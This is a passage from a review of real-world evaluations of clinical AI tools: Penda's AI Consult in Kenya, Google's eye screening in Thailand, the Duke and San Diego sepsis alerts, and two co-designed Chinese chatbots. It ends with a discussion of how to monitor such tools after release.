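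After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests fewer failures with the tool, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with it. Patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a small improvement.

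Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The trial confirmed the gains in recorded care but did not show that patients got better more often. Some officers in the control group may have learned from the alerts in the earlier study, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

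The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Since it had rated nearly 92% of the alerts as safe, officers disregarding good advice was probably a more common problem than bad advice. Penda added no incentives during the trial, so its results are a better guide to ordinary use than those of the coached study.

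OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance to develop the tool but had no part in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. Serious harm was rare, with 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. These numbers are too small to compare safety.

Averages can hide benefits to individuals. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credited an alert with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. This case shows that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or misleads someone.

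### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Several years before Penda's study, a Google team also found problems by watching staff at work. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, interviewed and observed staff at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's model to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs. The model had been about as accurate as specialists in laboratory tests.

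Those tests had mostly used good photographs. At the clinics, nurses often took pictures in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease, and some would have had to take time off work to travel. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected needless referrals.

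Measuring the model's accuracy on the images it graded could not have revealed any of this. The team later changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before referring anyone. Nurses had been using the system for some time by then, so their observations came too late to shape the first release, but they changed patients' care. The study also shows that developers can report embarrassing findings about their own product.

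### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early antibiotics. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a tool called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour the chance that a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) is the main account of how the tool was introduced.

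*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed how staff would use a model's predictions while the model was still in development and the hospital could still change what happened after a prediction. They built a web page that lists the hospital's patients and their risk. The paper does not name patients among the groups involved in the design.

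The six-month pilot showed that the system worked reliably, but its effect on care is less clear. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits it with improvements, but the figures it gives for prompt antibiotics (62%) and blood cultures (90%) describe care before the launch. The evaluation covered 32,003 patients in a single group, according to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Without a comparison group, any fall in deaths could have come from other changes at the hospital.

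The evidence on deaths is stronger for COMPOSER, a different sepsis tool that alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* compares 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after its introduction. The hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards than expected, and staff followed the recommended steps 5 percentage points more often. Nurses reported alerting a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But nurses may have been quicker to call a doctor about obviously ill patients, who would have received antibiotics quickly anyway.

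*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence on sepsis deaths comes from non-randomised studies. It finds the San Diego study more convincing than a study of another alert system, which compared patients whose teams responded promptly with patients whose teams did not. A randomised trial in Thailand measured treatment rather than deaths. With an AI alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. None of these studies compared its alert with one built without clinicians, so they can't show how much the clinicians' involvement contributed.

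### Chatbots that patients helped to design

Patients helped design two Chinese chatbots that researchers have since tested in large trials. One, PreA, takes a patient's history before a hospital appointment and writes a report for the specialist, including possible diagnoses and tests. Tao, Zhou and colleagues designed it with 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 doctors from 11 provinces (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026).

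These participants tried to provoke harmful or biased answers, and the team revised the chatbot's instructions in response. They also influenced the length of conversations (eight to ten exchanges), the criteria for judging them and the chatbot's simpler language. The team then tested the chatbot on simulated patients with the difficulties that community members had described. Patients helped decide what to test as well as how the tool looked.

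In a trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals, specialists spent 3.14 minutes with patients who had used the PreA chatbot by themselves and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Patients who had used PreA rated communication as easier (3.99 compared with 3.44 out of 5). But they had spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so the whole process took them longer. Specialists rated PreA's reports far above the control group's, which contained only the patient's age and sex.

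Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients came to harm. Tao and colleagues found that specialists' notes looked much the same with and without PreA, and took this as a sign that specialists weren't copying from it. Basu argues that checking when specialists accepted or rejected PreA's suggestions would give stronger evidence.

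Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design works better than training a model on local conversations. They trained a copy of the co-designed chatbot on 515 recorded consultations and compared it with the original on 300 simulated patients. The original scored 4.67 out of 5 for diagnosis and the copy scored 2.47. However, both versions had been through co-design, and the extra training overrode the co-designed instructions when the two conflicted. The experiment shows that imitating hurried consultations can make a chatbot worse, but it can't show what patients contributed.

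The other chatbot, P&P Care, gives health advice to people in the community. Its developers worked with 20 patients and carers and 16 health workers. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* reports that they made a short video on beginning a conversation after an older woman told them she was afraid of not knowing how to start. In a pilot in mountainous areas, only four of ten people completed a consultation because the internet connection was poor, so the engineers added functions that work offline.

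*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a trial in which all 2,113 participants used the chatbot and half first received short lessons. Those who had the lessons showed more awareness of their health needs (2.95 compared with 2.34 out of 5), though they didn't rate their own awareness significantly higher. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial can show that the lessons helped but not whether the chatbot did.

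The developers also report that every response in the trial, across more than 21,000 conversational turns, was safe and free of invented facts. There is reason to doubt this, since reviewers of AI Consult found invented or garbled content in 3.4% of records. P&P Care's built-in filters may have removed many errors, but the checks may also have been lenient. The researchers told participants not to manage an illness on the chatbot's advice without a clinician, so the trial provides little evidence about the harm that could follow if people did. Both trials recruited people to use a chatbot, and neither measured how many kept using it afterwards.

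### Monitoring after release

A trial tests one version of a tool on one group of patients. The AI Consult trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o that didn't exist when the earlier study ran, and Penda designed the tool so that it could switch to another model. An update could improve most answers and still make advice worse for some patients, such as pregnant women, and a trial of the older version would not show this.

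Patients can also differ from those in the original data. Epic, an electronic records company, sold a widely used sepsis model whose first version used the same weights for patient characteristics at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that independent evaluations found this version performed poorly. Epic trains the second version on each hospital's own data. Duke's team instead tested its model before expansion, using patients from another health system's emergency departments (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*).

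User feedback is the easiest form of monitoring, but it can miss harmful advice. Officers' ratings of the first version of AI Consult were 99.5% positive. Yet in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Officers had carried 67 of these into their final notes. The tool had also led officers to remove a risk from their own notes in 118 cases.

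Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the early months had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of recommendations had been harmful by the audit's standards, the chance of finding none in the 99 usable cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have used different standards or looked at quite different cases. Developers who check their own tool therefore need outside reviewers, or at least a published definition of harm.

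Incident reports reveal even less. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, and none listed the tool's advice as a cause. Patients may not complain about poor care either. In the same study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group had got the medicines they wanted.

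Regular review of a random sample is more reliable, but the sample has to be large. Suppose that 4.2% of red alerts are unsafe, as in the trial, and doctors review 100 a month. They would find about four unsafe alerts in an average month, but eight or more by chance in roughly 6% of months, so they could easily mistake a doubling of the error rate for chance. If they reviewed 1,000 alerts a month, a rise from 42 to 84 would be unmistakable. Penda records more than 8,000 of the model's responses a day, so the number of reviewers limits the sample size.

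A team could check an update on real visits by first running it without showing officers the results, as Penda did with the tool in its comparison group. Counting alerts is less useful because officers' practice changes too. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which Korom and colleagues interpret as learning. After a model update, the same fall could mean that the model was failing to detect problems. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda decides how closely to monitor it.
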